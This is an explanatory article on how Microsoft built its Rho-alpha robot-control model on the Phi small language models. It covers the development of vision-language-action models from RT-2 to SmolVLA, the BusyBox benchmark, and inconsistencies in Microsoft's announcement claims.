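# How Microsoft built its Rho-alpha robot model on the Phi family of small models

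## What a vision-language-action model is, and what the Phi family is

Rho-alpha is a robot-control model from Microsoft Research that turns instructions in ordinary English into movements of two robot arms. Microsoft announced it on 21 January 2026 on the web page *Advancing AI for the physical world*, calling it the company's first robotics model derived from Phi, a family of small language models. Organisations that wanted to try it had to apply to an early access programme. That September, in *Rho*, Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented a family of robot models called Rho, also from Microsoft Research and built on Phi. They released the weights (the trained models themselves) for anyone to download. Microsoft gave no size, design or success rate for Rho-alpha, so nobody outside the company can say how far the September figures for Rho apply to it.

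### From an instruction to a movement

One of the January videos shows a robot using a BusyBox, a Microsoft Research test device with buttons, switches, sliders, wires and a knob. The robot is told to "Push the green button with the right gripper". To do this, a system has to find the green button in its camera images, work out which arm "right gripper" refers to and not use the other, and send the motors a stream of numbers that moves the gripper to the button.

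*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a 2025 survey by Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, defines a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a system that requires images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands. A program that picks "press" from a menu of ready-made skills is not a VLA under this definition, however well it understands the instruction, because it doesn't generate the commands directly.

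A VLA gets its understanding from a vision-language model, or VLM, which takes images and text and produces text. A VLM could use a photograph of the BusyBox to tell a user where the green button is, but it could not press the button. Most builders of VLAs therefore take an existing VLM, called the backbone, and attach a component that produces motion. In Rho, this component is a smaller network, the action expert, which generates movements by a method called flow matching.

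Microsoft has published Rho's design, and the button instruction can illustrate how it works. Up to three cameras, some in fixed positions and some on the robot's wrists, supply one picture each. The backbone combines the pictures and the words into one internal representation, a long table of numbers in which those for the word "green" and those for the green patch in the image can influence each other. The action expert uses that table and the current position of the arms to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands predicted all at once. In Bagaria and colleagues' training data, a chunk covered about one second and held at most 50 commands. Each command specifies, for each arm, how far to shift the gripper, how to turn it and how wide to open it. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk, then takes new pictures and repeats the process. Predicting a whole chunk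 can limit the buildup of small errors that occurs when a model predicts every step separately.

Such commands make sense only for a particular robot. Engineers call a specific machine, with its arms, grippers, cameras and control conventions, an embodiment. Two robots may differ in joint count, arm length and camera placement, so the commands that bring one gripper to the green button may send another into the table. Kawaharazuka and colleagues list transferring skills between embodiments among the field's main unsolved problems. For this reason, Rho comes in versions for three dual-arm robots.

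### Why robot builders start from web images and text

A VLA learns largely by imitation. In teleoperation, the standard method, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and every command. These recordings, paired with a written instruction, are called demonstration data. Each hour of recording takes at least an hour of a person's time, plus a robot, a room and objects to handle. Kawaharazuka and colleagues call good demonstrations expensive and hard to scale, and note that few datasets contain images, language and actions together. In its January announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that robot data is generally lacking at the scale pretraining needs, especially data that includes touch. Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington, who works with the company, added in the announcement that teleoperation is impractical or impossible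 in many settings.

For each of the three robots, the Rho team had roughly 260 to 300 hours of physical demonstrations to teach the model that machine's controls. Microsoft trained its language model phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first stage of training. Hours and tokens can't be converted directly, but by any plausible conversion the robot data is far smaller.

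Web images and text partly make up for the shortage of robot recordings. A VLM trained on millions of captioned pictures already connects words such as "green", "button" and "right" with what they look like, so the robot recordings can be used to teach movement. But web data contain no motor commands, so a model trained on them may recognise a button without being able to determine how far to lower the arm. Kawaharazuka and colleagues warn that a model pretrained on web data may transfer poorly to robot tasks for this reason.

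Builders therefore finetune a pretrained model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples of the task they want it to do. Finetuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, starting from the values learned in pretraining. Kawaharazuka and colleagues expect most practitioners to work this way and very few to train a VLA from scratch. Finetuning is also nearly unavoidable at present, because existing models still rarely succeed on tasks and in surroundings that were not in their training. Bagaria and colleagues note this limitation, and they designed Rho to need few demonstrations for each new task.

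A robot's pretrained backbone should also be small. Unlike a chatbot, which can take several seconds to reply, it has to process new images repeatedly while the arms are moving, often on limited hardware. It also shares time and memory with the network that produces the movements. Bagaria and colleagues give these constraints as their reason for choosing Phi, whose developers had spent three years trying to get as much ability as possible out of few parameters.

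### Phi: small models and chosen data

In 2023, developers usually improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead worked on the quality of the text, specifically computer code. They looked through samples of the public code that others used for training and found much of it useless to a learner, because it depended on missing files, consisted of long lists of settings, or buried algorithms in undocumented functions. They conjectured that a model would learn better from material with the qualities of a good textbook.

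They built such material in two ways. First, they had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, grade about 100,000 code samples for their educational value to a beginner. They trained a simple classifier on the grades and used it to cut more than 35 billion tokens of public code to about 6 billion. Second, they had the cheaper GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A language model repeatedly asked for a textbook tends to write much the same one, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader in its requests.

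The resulting model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions. StarCoder, which had 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, had scored 33.6%. GPT-3.5 had scored 47% and GPT-4 67%.

The team's controlled comparisons are better evidence than this ranking, since they change only the data. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at about 12% on HumanEval. The same model reached nearly 18% on the filtered code, with far less training, and 20% when the synthetic textbooks were added. The exercises had a larger effect, raising the full-sized model's score from 29% to 51%. Part of that gain probably came from practice at the test's format, since the exercises also give a description followed by a function to complete. Gunasekar and colleagues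 did remove exercises that resembled HumanEval problems. For commercial reasons, they also withheld some details of how they generated the synthetic data, which makes the result harder for others to repeat.

Later versions extended the idea beyond code. For phi-1.5, Microsoft chose 20,000 topics and generated roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like prose on science, daily life and common sense. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the only training text not written by a model was 6 billion tokens of filtered code reused from phi-1. Microsoft claimed that phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched or beat models up to 25 times larger on complex benchmarks. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes compressing the 3.8-billion-parameter phi-3-mini to about 1.8 gigabytes and running it offline on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens a second.

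By the end of 2024, the developers had a clearer account of why synthetic text might teach a model better than human writing. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who writes up a maths solution and may put the final answer first. A language model learns by predicting each token from those before it, so it must predict that answer without the steps that lead to it. Text generated by a language model avoids this problem because each token was itself predicted from the preceding ones. The researchers also found that human writing remained indispensable. Questions collected from people worked substantially better than synthetic ones, and small errors in the human-written passages used to seed synthetic text badly damaged the results. Their 14-billion-parameter phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o, which had been used to help train it, on graduate-level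 science questions and competition mathematics.

The important step for robotics was adding vision to the Phi models. The phi-3.5 series of 2024 included phi-3.5-Vision, a 4.2-billion-parameter model that accepts one or several images along with text. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes the multimodal models that followed, for which Microsoft reused phi-4's synthetic data in a training set of 5 trillion tokens.

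### What the small models do not know

Critics of Phi have complained from early on that the models do better in tests than in use, and that they know too little about the world. The developers limited that knowledge on purpose. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives the example of a Premier League football result, which might be useful training data for a very large model but is worth deleting for a small one, to leave more capacity for reasoning. The effect is plain in the developers' own scores, published in that report and by Abdin and colleagues.

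| Test | What it asks for | Phi model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | phi-3-mini: 68.8 | GPT-3.5: 71.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | phi-3-mini: 64.0 | GPT-3.5: 85.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | phi-4: 80.4 | GPT-4o: 74.6 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | phi-4: 3.0 | GPT-4o: 39.4 |

Better data did not fix this problem. Abdin and colleagues found that, after pretraining, phi-4 scored higher than its equally large predecessor on seven of eight benchmarks but 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA.

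In *I Don't Understand This Model*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user complained that phi-4 filled stories about popular subjects with absurd errors. The user blamed its makers for stripping out what millions of people know while keeping rarely used fields, such as virology, that appear in MMLU. In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Goedecke writes that each Phi release scored impressively on benchmarks and then disappointed in practice. He thinks this is because a developer who generates the training data would be foolish not to generate some that resembles the tests. Goedecke works at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and writes only from public information. His suspicion about the tests is reasonable, but he offers no measurements, and he goes too far in saying that the Phi models learned exclusively from synthetic data. Most of phi-1's tokens were filtered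 human code, and phi-4 also used web text.

To address the charge that Phi models had memorised test questions, Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft tested phi-4 on the American school mathematics competitions of November 2024. These took place after the team had collected all its training data, and the team ran the test only after fixing every training choice. Phi-4 beat much larger models, though the comparison left out systems that reason at length before answering. The result is a convincing reply to the charge of memorisation in mathematics, but it does not address the complaint about breadth. The phi-3 team conceded that complaint, saying that so small a model lacks room for many facts, and suggested connecting it to a search engine.

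A search engine is little help to a robot arm while it is moving, but the arm has little need for facts like football results. It needs to know what everyday objects look like and where they are relative to one another, and none of the scores in the table measures that. Bagaria and colleagues judged that the data used to train the newest Phi vision model put too little direct emphasis on physical relationships, so they added material on pointing, counting and spatial reference before training their backbone for control.

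### Where Phi stands at the end of 2026

The data method is still in use but no longer new. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, treats synthetic textbook-style data as an ordinary option when suitable text does not exist, with a second model to grade the output and a check that no test questions have leaked into the data.

Microsoft is replacing some Phi models with a different small model, Aion Instruct. In June, Microsoft (2026) offered developers a preview of Aion Instruct in its Edge browser, which had used Phi-4-mini. Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that it had replaced Phi-4-mini in Edge by November. In *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, Al-Joundi (2026) described a plan to replace the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi Silica in Windows with Aion Instruct, which has 2.3 billion parameters and accepts about nine times as much text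 at once. General availability is due in late January 2027.

Microsoft does not appear to have released a Phi-5. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (March 2026) describes what seems to be the latest general-purpose Phi model, which answers questions about photographs, documents, charts and screens. Phi-Phy, the 4.68-billion-parameter backbone of Rho, is a newer and much smaller member of the family.

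## How small backbones came into robot control, 2023 to 2025

Phi-Phy has 4.68 billion parameters, which would have been unusually small for a robot backbone in 2023 but was larger than most by 2026. The largest version of RT-2, Google DeepMind's July 2023 VLA, had 55 billion parameters. Two years later, Hugging Face released a VLA with less than half a billion. Builders wanted models that ran faster and on cheaper hardware, and a change in how the models produced movements did much to make small ones workable.

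### Movements written as text

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) adapted existing VLMs to control a robot without adding new parts to the models. A VLM produces only text, so they wrote movements as text. A command for their one-armed robot had eight components: three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it, one for how far to open it and one for signalling that the task was finished. They divided the range of each continuous component into 256 steps and wrote the command as a row of whole numbers, such as "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". They then trained the VLM to produce such a row when asked what the robot should do next. They mixed these training examples with the VLM's original web data to preserve what it had already learned.

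Brohan and colleagues used two Google VLMs, PaLI-X in sizes of 55 and 5 billion parameters and PaLM-E with 12 billion. They chose large models because they held that a model must be large to know enough to interpret so many kinds of image. On tasks from the training recordings, the 55-billion version succeeded 91% of the time, no better than the 92% of RT-1, Google's earlier robot model, which had 35 million parameters and no VLM. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, and also beat the 5-billion version. The web pretraining helped the robot recognise what was in front of it but, as Brohan and colleagues acknowledge, taught it no new motions.

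A model of 55 billion parameters was far too large for a computer on the robot, so the team ran it on Google's own chips in a data centre and sent one to three commands per second over a network. The 5-billion version was still slow, at about five commands per second, partly because a language model produces one token at a time and each token needs another pass through the model.

OpenVLA (2024) kept the text format but used a smaller backbone. Its developers, from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions, finetuned Prismatic-7B, a VLM built around Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. OpenVLA produced about six commands per second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2.

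This result doesn't show that smaller models are better, because OpenVLA had other advantages. It was trained on 970,000 demonstrations, compared with 350,000 for RT-2-X. OpenVLA's developers also cleaned the data more carefully and used a vision encoder (the part that turns pictures into numbers) that captured spatial detail better. RT-2-X remained ahead on tasks that depended on concepts from the web. The developers chose Prismatic because it outperformed two other VLMs in early trials and came with convenient code. They lacked the computing power to test how the backbone's size affected control and listed this as an open question.

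One of their experiments shows how much speed matters. To save memory, they stored each of the model's parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The 8-bit version ran slowly on their test hardware, at 1.2 commands per second, and its success rate was 58%, down from 71% at 16 bits. The 4-bit version ran at 3 commands per second and succeeded 72% of the time. Both versions predicted recorded actions equally well in tests without a robot, so the developers blamed the delay for the 8-bit version's lower success rate. The robot's controller had run at 5 commands per second when people recorded the training data.

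Delicate work with two arms needs much higher rates. ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, takes 50 commands per second, which OpenVLA could not supply.

### A separate network for movement

In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by no longer using the language model to write the commands. Their company, Physical Intelligence, added an action expert of 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, a Google VLM with 3 billion. The backbone runs once per chunk of 50 commands. The action expert then starts with random numbers in place of those commands and refines all of them together in ten passes, reusing the backbone's stored results each time.

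A command for two arms has 14 values in π0's format, so a chunk of 50 commands has 700. A model that writes commands as text, at one token per value, would need 700 passes through its backbone. π0 needs one backbone pass and ten passes through its action expert, a network a tenth the size. On an RTX 4090, encoding three camera images took 14 milliseconds, the backbone pass took 32 and the ten action expert passes took 27, for a total of 73 milliseconds to produce commands for up to a second of movement.

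Black and colleagues said they chose PaliGemma because it was convenient and its small size was useful for real-time control. They trained OpenVLA on their own data for comparison, and π0 did far better at folding shirts, clearing tables and bagging groceries. They attributed OpenVLA's poor results to its inability to produce action chunks. They also built a 470-million-parameter model that produced chunks but had no VLM backbone, and it too beat OpenVLA, which was about fifteen times larger. The comparison was somewhat unequal because much of the data came from robots that ran at rates OpenVLA was not designed for, but it suggests that on dexterous tasks the way a model produced its commands mattered more than its size. The backbone still helped with language, since the 470-million-parameter model followed instructions much less accurately than π0.

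Some robot control models produced movements as continuous values before π0. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites Octo, which had only 93 million parameters and generated movements by diffusion, a close relative of flow matching. But Octo had no pretrained VLM, and in OpenVLA's tests it often handled the wrong object. π0 combined a VLM's understanding with continuous output.

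The new output also worked with a larger backbone. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version of OpenVLA that kept its 7-billion-parameter language model but replaced the final layer with a small network that produces continuous values. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the same work had the model predict actions in chunks and produce all the values in parallel, to make it faster and more successful.

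The separate action expert gave builders a new way to shrink a backbone. A model that writes commands as text needs all its layers, because the last one produces the words. An action expert can take its information from a middle layer, so the builder can discard the layers above it.

### Below three billion parameters

Nvidia took advantage of this in *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots. Its backbone, a version of Nvidia's Eagle-2 VLM, accounts for 1.34 billion of its 2.2 billion parameters. The developers found that using the output of the backbone's middle layer instead of its last made the model faster and raised its success rate. They don't explain the backbone's overall size in their description of the architecture. The backbone runs 10 times per second, and the action module supplies 120 commands per second.

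Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues went furthest in *SmolVLA* (2025). They wanted a model that people could train on a single graphics card and run on consumer hardware, even without a graphics card. They started with SmolVLM-2, a VLM with about 500 million parameters, and kept only the first 16 of its 32 language layers. In a simulated test, this lowered the score by less than two percentage points compared with keeping all 32. Using a complete 256-million-parameter VLM instead lowered it by more than four. They also limited each camera picture to 64 tokens. The finished model has 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the action expert.

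On three tasks with a cheap 3D-printed arm (picking up, stacking and sorting cubes), SmolVLA averaged 78%, compared with 62% for π0. But Shukor and colleagues had pretrained SmolVLA on volunteers' recordings from the same type of arm, and without that pretraining it scored 52%. Its lead over π0, which is seven times larger, seems to come from familiarity with the robot rather than from an equally capable backbone.

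| Model | Backbone | Parameters | Commands per second | Developers' reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023) | PaLI-X | 55 billion (also a 5-billion version) | 1–3 (about 5 for the smaller version) | Broad knowledge requires a large model |
| OpenVLA (2024) | Prismatic-7B | 7 billion | About 6 | Best of three VLMs tried, convenient code; effect of size untested |
| π0 (2024) | PaliGemma | 3 billion, plus 0.3 billion in the action expert | Up to 50 | Convenience; small size helps real-time control |
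| GR00T N1 (2025) | Eagle-2 | 1.34 billion of 2.2 billion | 120 | None given for size; middle layer used for speed and success |
| SmolVLA (2025) | SmolVLM-2, half its language layers | About 0.35 billion of 0.45 billion | 30 | Cheap training, consumer hardware |

The rates are only roughly comparable, because the models ran on different hardware. They also measure how often commands were sent to the motors, not how often the model used new camera images. RT-2 and OpenVLA used a new image for every command. On its fastest robots, π0 executed 25 commands per set of images, so it used new images twice a second, less often than OpenVLA at full speed. In its main physical tests, SmolVLA executed all 50 commands in a chunk, which takes about 1.7 seconds, before using new images.

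An object can slip or roll away in that time. When Shukor and colleagues varied the interval in simulation, the success rate fell from 83% with new pictures every 10 commands to 52% with new pictures every 50. Predicting in chunks still helped. When new pictures were taken after every command, a version trained to predict 50 commands at a time succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a version trained to predict one. Predicting far ahead while taking new pictures often therefore worked best, and this is easier with a fast backbone.

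Backbones have since settled somewhat above SmolVLA's size. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) gives a range of 500 million to 7 billion parameters for recent models, with most between 2 and 4 billion. Phi-Phy is slightly above that middle range. Rho's open competitors in 2026 included MolmoAct2, as well as π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which succeeded two of the models in the table. *ScaleVLA* (2026), by contrast, is about scaling VLAs to 552 billion parameters.

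### Microsoft's robot models before Rho-alpha

Microsoft researchers worked on robot models throughout these years, mostly without Phi. In March 2023, *PLEX* (Thomas, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) addressed the shortage of robot recordings by using videos of object handling, which are plentiful. The model learned general movement routines from a small number of robot recordings not tied to particular tasks, and learned how to plan specific tasks from a much larger number of videos. It performed well in two simulated environments, Meta-World and Robosuite. PLEX could not have used Phi, because Microsoft did not publish phi-1 until that June.

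Magma was a much larger project, intended to produce one model that could operate both computer screens and robot arms. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built it on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, for a total of 8.6 billion parameters. Their paper, *Magma*, mentions Phi-3-Vision only as an example of a common VLM design. They followed OpenVLA in writing robot actions as text tokens, although π0 had shown an alternative a few months earlier. Microsoft was using a larger backbone than OpenVLA's while other developers were turning to smaller ones.

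Magma's new idea was how it labeled its training data. Clicking a button and moving a gripper have little in common as outputs, and simply combining screen and robot data made the model worse at both tasks. So Yang and colleagues drew numbered marks on the training images, over buttons on a screen or a robot arm and the objects around it, and trained the model to choose the right mark. For videos, they also trained it to predict the path each mark would follow, which let it learn from footage of people at work. In a simulator, without further finetuning, Magma succeeded on 52% of trials with Google's robot, compared with 32% for OpenVLA. Magma scored 38% when trained without the marks and paths, so they account for most of its lead.

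*TwinVLA* (2025), to which Microsoft researchers contributed, addresses a different shortage, that of two-armed demonstrations. Most public recordings show a single arm. The team took a VLA trained on one arm, made two copies and joined them so that they could coordinate. Without any two-armed pretraining, the resulting model outperformed RDT-1B, a two-armed model of similar size, and came closer to the performance of π0, which had learned from a large private collection of two-armed data. TwinVLA has roughly a billion parameters in all, too few to include a Phi vision model such as phi-3.5-Vision, which is about four times as large.

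The likely exception is the model in *TraceVLA* (2024), whose authors include Jianwei Yang and Jianfeng Gao of the Magma team and Andrey Kolobov of the PLEX team. *TraceVLA* gives a robot model visual traces of movement to improve its sense of space and time. One version, with about 4 billion parameters, appears to have used Phi-3-Vision as its backbone. If so, Microsoft researchers had tried Phi in a robot more than a year before the company announced Rho-alpha as its first robotics model derived from Phi. That description would then be accurate only if it excludes research prototypes. By January 2026, small backbones were common and Microsoft had already released its own VLA, Magma. With Rho-alpha, the company first presented a robot model based on Phi under its own name.

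## January 2026: what Microsoft announced and what it showed

Microsoft presented Rho-alpha on a single web page with ten short videos. Microsoft said it had trained the model on physical demonstrations, simulated robot movements and web data in the form of a very large set of questions and answers about images. Google had similarly used web data to train RT-2. Microsoft was testing Rho-alpha on two-armed robots and humanoids. After the early access programme, it planned to release the model through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models.

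### The meaning of "VLA+"

Microsoft called Rho-alpha a "VLA+" because it extends what a VLA usually senses and how it usually learns. Rho-alpha receives readings from touch sensors in addition to the usual inputs, and the team was working on adding force readings. Touch helps most when cameras can't see the point of contact, such as when a gripper hides the plug it is pushing into a socket.

VLAs normally stop learning when their training ends, but Microsoft wanted Rho-alpha to keep improving from people's corrections after a customer starts using the robot. When the robot gets stuck, a person takes over with a device such as a 3D mouse (a desktop controller with a knob that the user pushes and twists), and the model learns from the correction.

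"VLA+" does not stand for a particular design. Any VLA with extra senses and extra ways of learning would qualify under Microsoft's description.

### The videos

Six of the videos show a robot working on the BusyBox. The instructions are to push the green button with the right gripper, pull out the red wire, flip the top switch on, turn the knob to position 5, rotate the box clockwise and move the top slider to position 2. In three more videos, a pair of UR5e industrial arms with touch sensors inserts a plug into a surge protector, puts a tray into a toolbox and closes it, and takes the tray out again. The tenth video shows a humanoid robot and has no instruction. The nine task videos play at real speed.

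The plug video is the most informative because it includes a failure. According to Microsoft's caption, the right arm had difficulty inserting the plug and a person helped it in real time. Touch should be especially useful for fitting a plug into a socket, but it was not enough in the one attempt Microsoft published. eWeek's *Microsoft Debuts Rho-alpha Robotics Model for Next Phase of ‘Physical AI’* (2026) reasonably took this as a sign that practical deployments may need people to step in when something unusual happens.

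The video also gives no evidence that the robot learns. A person corrects it, but Microsoft published no later attempt in which the robot did better as a result.

### What the BusyBox tests

In *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox*, Fortier, Adamson and colleagues (2026) describe the BusyBox as a test of whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar object whose parts work in familiar ways. They call this ability affordance generalisation. An affordance is a use that an object offers. A button, for example, can be pressed. A person who has learned to use one BusyBox can use any other at once, and the team wanted to know how close VLAs come to doing the same.

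The BusyBox consists of six 3D-printed modules that snap together: buttons, sliders, a knob, switches, wires and a display. A researcher can swap or rotate the modules to make a box that looks new but works the same way. If a robot has only memorised where the green button was, it will reach for the wrong place on the new box.

Fortier and colleagues recorded 1,993 demonstrations on one arrangement of modules, which they call the canonical box, using Mobile Aloha, a mobile version of the ALOHA robot. Before each demonstration, a script told the operator how to set the controls and where to put the box. The control settings and the box's position therefore vary across the recordings, but the modules stay in the same places relative to one another.

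The team then finetuned two strong open models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, on these recordings. Each model received the same 60 instructions on three boxes: the canonical one, one with three modules moved, and one on which all five working modules had a new position or orientation. An attempt succeeded only if the task was complete after 30 seconds and all the other controls were in their original state.

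Both models performed fairly well on the canonical box, much worse on the partly rearranged one and poorly on the fully rearranged one. When a module was not in its usual place, π0.5 often froze until time ran out. GR00T N1.6 almost always reached for the module's old position, although one camera had the whole box in view at the start. Fortier and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the arm positions from training and relied too little on that camera.

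Rearranging some modules also hurt performance on others. Both models got worse at flipping switches on the partly rearranged box, where the switches had not moved but the wires now sat directly above them. On the fully rearranged box, GR00T N1.6 failed every wire task, although the wire module had only been turned upside down. It often pulled out a wire, but always one of the wrong colour.

Fortier and colleagues had reported an even worse result in an earlier version of the paper, presented at a 2025 robotics workshop. After finetuning on 1,042 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 18 of 60 attempts on the canonical box and in none of the 120 on two rearranged boxes, and without finetuning it failed every time.

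The newer models look much better on the canonical box, but the test had also become easier. The team now had nearly twice as many demonstrations, including several hundred that started from positions where models tended to get stuck. The script rotated the box by at most 20 degrees, down from 60. The researchers also dropped wire insertion from the test because neither model could consistently manage it even one time in ten. They replaced it with moving the whole box, which had the most successes of any category on the fully rearranged box.

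The January videos of Rho-alpha cover the same six categories as the 2026 test, and both leave out wire insertion. The 2025 scores for π0 give some idea of how hard these tasks are, even on the canonical box.

| Instruction in the January video | π0's successes on the same kind of task, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Push the green button with the right gripper | 4 of 10 |
| Pull out the red wire | 4 of 10 |
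| Flip the top switch on | 2 of 10 |
| Turn the knob to position 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Move the top slider to position 2 | 3 of 10 |
| Rotate the BusyBox clockwise | Not tested |
| No video (inserting a wire) | 0 of 10 |

One successful video per task proves little. A model that flips the switch two times in ten will succeed after about five attempts on average, and Microsoft did not say how many attempts it made. It also did not say whether the model had been trained on the arrangement in the videos. If it had, the videos show that Rho-alpha can learn tasks from demonstrations, which π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 could also do. Success on a rearranged box would have been much more impressive.

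Microsoft added *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* to its research site on 20 January, the day before it announced Rho-alpha. The paper contains no scores for Rho-alpha, although Andrey Kolobov, who co-wrote the paper, answered press questions about the model that week.

### What the announcement left out

Microsoft did not disclose how many parameters Rho-alpha had, which Phi model it came from, how its parts fitted together, how often it succeeded or how it compared with other models. Physical Intelligence had published all the equivalent details for π0 in 2024. Microsoft promised a technical description "in the coming months".

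Two days later, Kolobov, a research manager at Microsoft, outlined the design in comments for TechTalks' *Microsoft’s new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics*. Rho-alpha combines a Phi vision-language model with a much smaller action expert, the same broad arrangement as in π0. The touch readings bypass the vision-language model and go directly to the action expert, so that the robot can react more quickly to contact at its fingertips.

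Kolobov said a long-term goal was for the action expert, or part of it, to process touch at a much higher rate than images and words. TechTalks went further, concluding that the robot could respond to physical resistance "instantly".

The article also gives limits that Microsoft had left out of its announcement. Rho-alpha could not drive a robot's wheeled base or control the body of a humanoid, so the humanoid in the tenth video is not evidence that the model can make a robot walk. Most of its training data came from robots with two-finger grippers, and using it with a suction cup or a many-fingered hand would require further training.

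### Could Rho-alpha learn during use?

Microsoft gave conflicting accounts of whether learning from corrections already worked. In early February, the *Rho-Alpha* page on Azure AI Foundry Labs, the company's site for experimental projects, stated that "our work enables" continual improvement and that the model "can continue learning" from corrections while the robot runs. The announcement page had nearly identical text, but in March it stated that the team was "working toward enabling Rho-alpha to continually improve during deployment".

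By June, Microsoft had rewritten the Labs page and made the claim stronger. Microsoft now said that Rho-alpha "learns continually" from human corrections and adapts to new tasks "without an explicit retraining cycle". The July text of Microsoft's *Rho-Alpha* still contained both statements but no measurements to support them.

Press reports suggest that the announcement page originally made the stronger claim too. *Microsoft Research reveals Rho-alpha vision-language-action model for robots* (The Robot Report, 21 January 2026) states that the company "claimed that Rho-alpha can continually improve" with people's feedback. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, also described learning after deployment as a working feature in an article written that day, though it has since updated the article. eWeek's report of 22 January used the weaker wording, "working toward enabling".

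Microsoft most likely softened the sentence within about a day and left the Labs page as it was. It saved 60 revisions of the announcement, the last on 26 January, so it was still editing after publication. The evidence isn't conclusive, because The Robot Report paraphrased the sentence and may have missed a qualification.

Kolobov's comments to TechTalks don't settle the matter. He warned that a model learning from feedback on one task may get worse at tasks it is not practising "unless care is taken to combat this". TechTalks added that collecting corrections and updating the model at intervals could reduce this problem. Neither gave an example of a robot that had improved in use. The weaker wording is the safer guide to what Rho-alpha could do in January because it fits everything Microsoft showed.

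### Reactions, and the reason for choosing Phi

Much of the coverage repeated Microsoft's description. Turing Post, the most enthusiastic, called Rho-alpha "fundamentally different" from most VLAs and placed it at the end of a line of development that included π0 and SmolVLA. But it listed the parameter count as undisclosed and looked forward to the technical description.

Other writers were more reserved. TechRadar's reporter wrote in *Microsoft unveils first robotics model targeted at boosting physical AI* that the effectiveness of Microsoft's design choices "remains under evaluation". eWeek's writers thought robots could become easier to deploy where work changes often if models like Rho-alpha proved reliable. None of these writers reported trying the model, so they were judging it from Microsoft's text and videos and, in TechTalks' case, Kolobov's answers.

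Microsoft did not explain in January why it had built the model on Phi. It came closest to giving a reason on the later Labs page, where it wrote that Rho-alpha inherits the "efficiency and grounding characteristics" of its Phi backbone. Grounding here means connecting words with the things they refer to in an image. Microsoft also presented the model as a step towards using one family of small models for both computer screens and robot arms. Magma, an earlier model with a similar aim, used a backbone from Meta.

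These are plausible reasons, but Microsoft published no figures for speed or memory use, and no comparison with another backbone, to support them. Outsiders could not estimate the efficiency either, because they did not know which Phi model Rho-alpha used. The Phi vision models that Microsoft had released by March 2026 ranged from about 4 billion to 15 billion parameters, and a robot would run very differently with the smallest than with the largest.

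## The Phi backbone: from 15 billion parameters to 4.7 billion

Six months after announcing Rho-alpha, Microsoft had still not said which Phi model it came from. For Rho, the September model, Bagaria and colleagues report that they distilled the backbone, Phi-Phy, from Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which is about three times as large.

Rho-alpha cannot have come from the finished version of Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B. Microsoft announced Rho-alpha on 21 January, but its model card, *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026), lists 21 February as the end of training and 4 March as the release date. The robotics team may have used an unfinished version or an older Phi model.

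### The 15-billion-parameter model

Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B joins an existing image encoder, SigLIP 2, to an existing language model, Phi-4-Reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning is a version of the 14-billion-parameter phi-4 that works through problems in written steps. A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for words.

Developers call this design mid-fusion. The alternative, early fusion, uses one network for both image patches and words from the start. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision and the lessons of training a multimodal reasoning model* explains that early fusion can combine images and words more richly but needs much more computing power, memory and data. Mid-fusion let Microsoft reuse parts already trained on trillions of tokens.

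Microsoft's researchers paid particular attention to image detail because they had earlier found that vision-language models sometimes miss something in the picture and fail at tasks they could otherwise reason through. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* compares several ways of feeding large images to a 5-billion-parameter test version. Encoders that accept images of varying size did best overall. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 3,600 patches per image, roughly the detail of a 720p video frame, nearly doubled the score on ScreenSpot-Pro, from 9.2 to 17.5. In this test, a model must find small items on high-resolution screens. Scores on three other tests changed much less.

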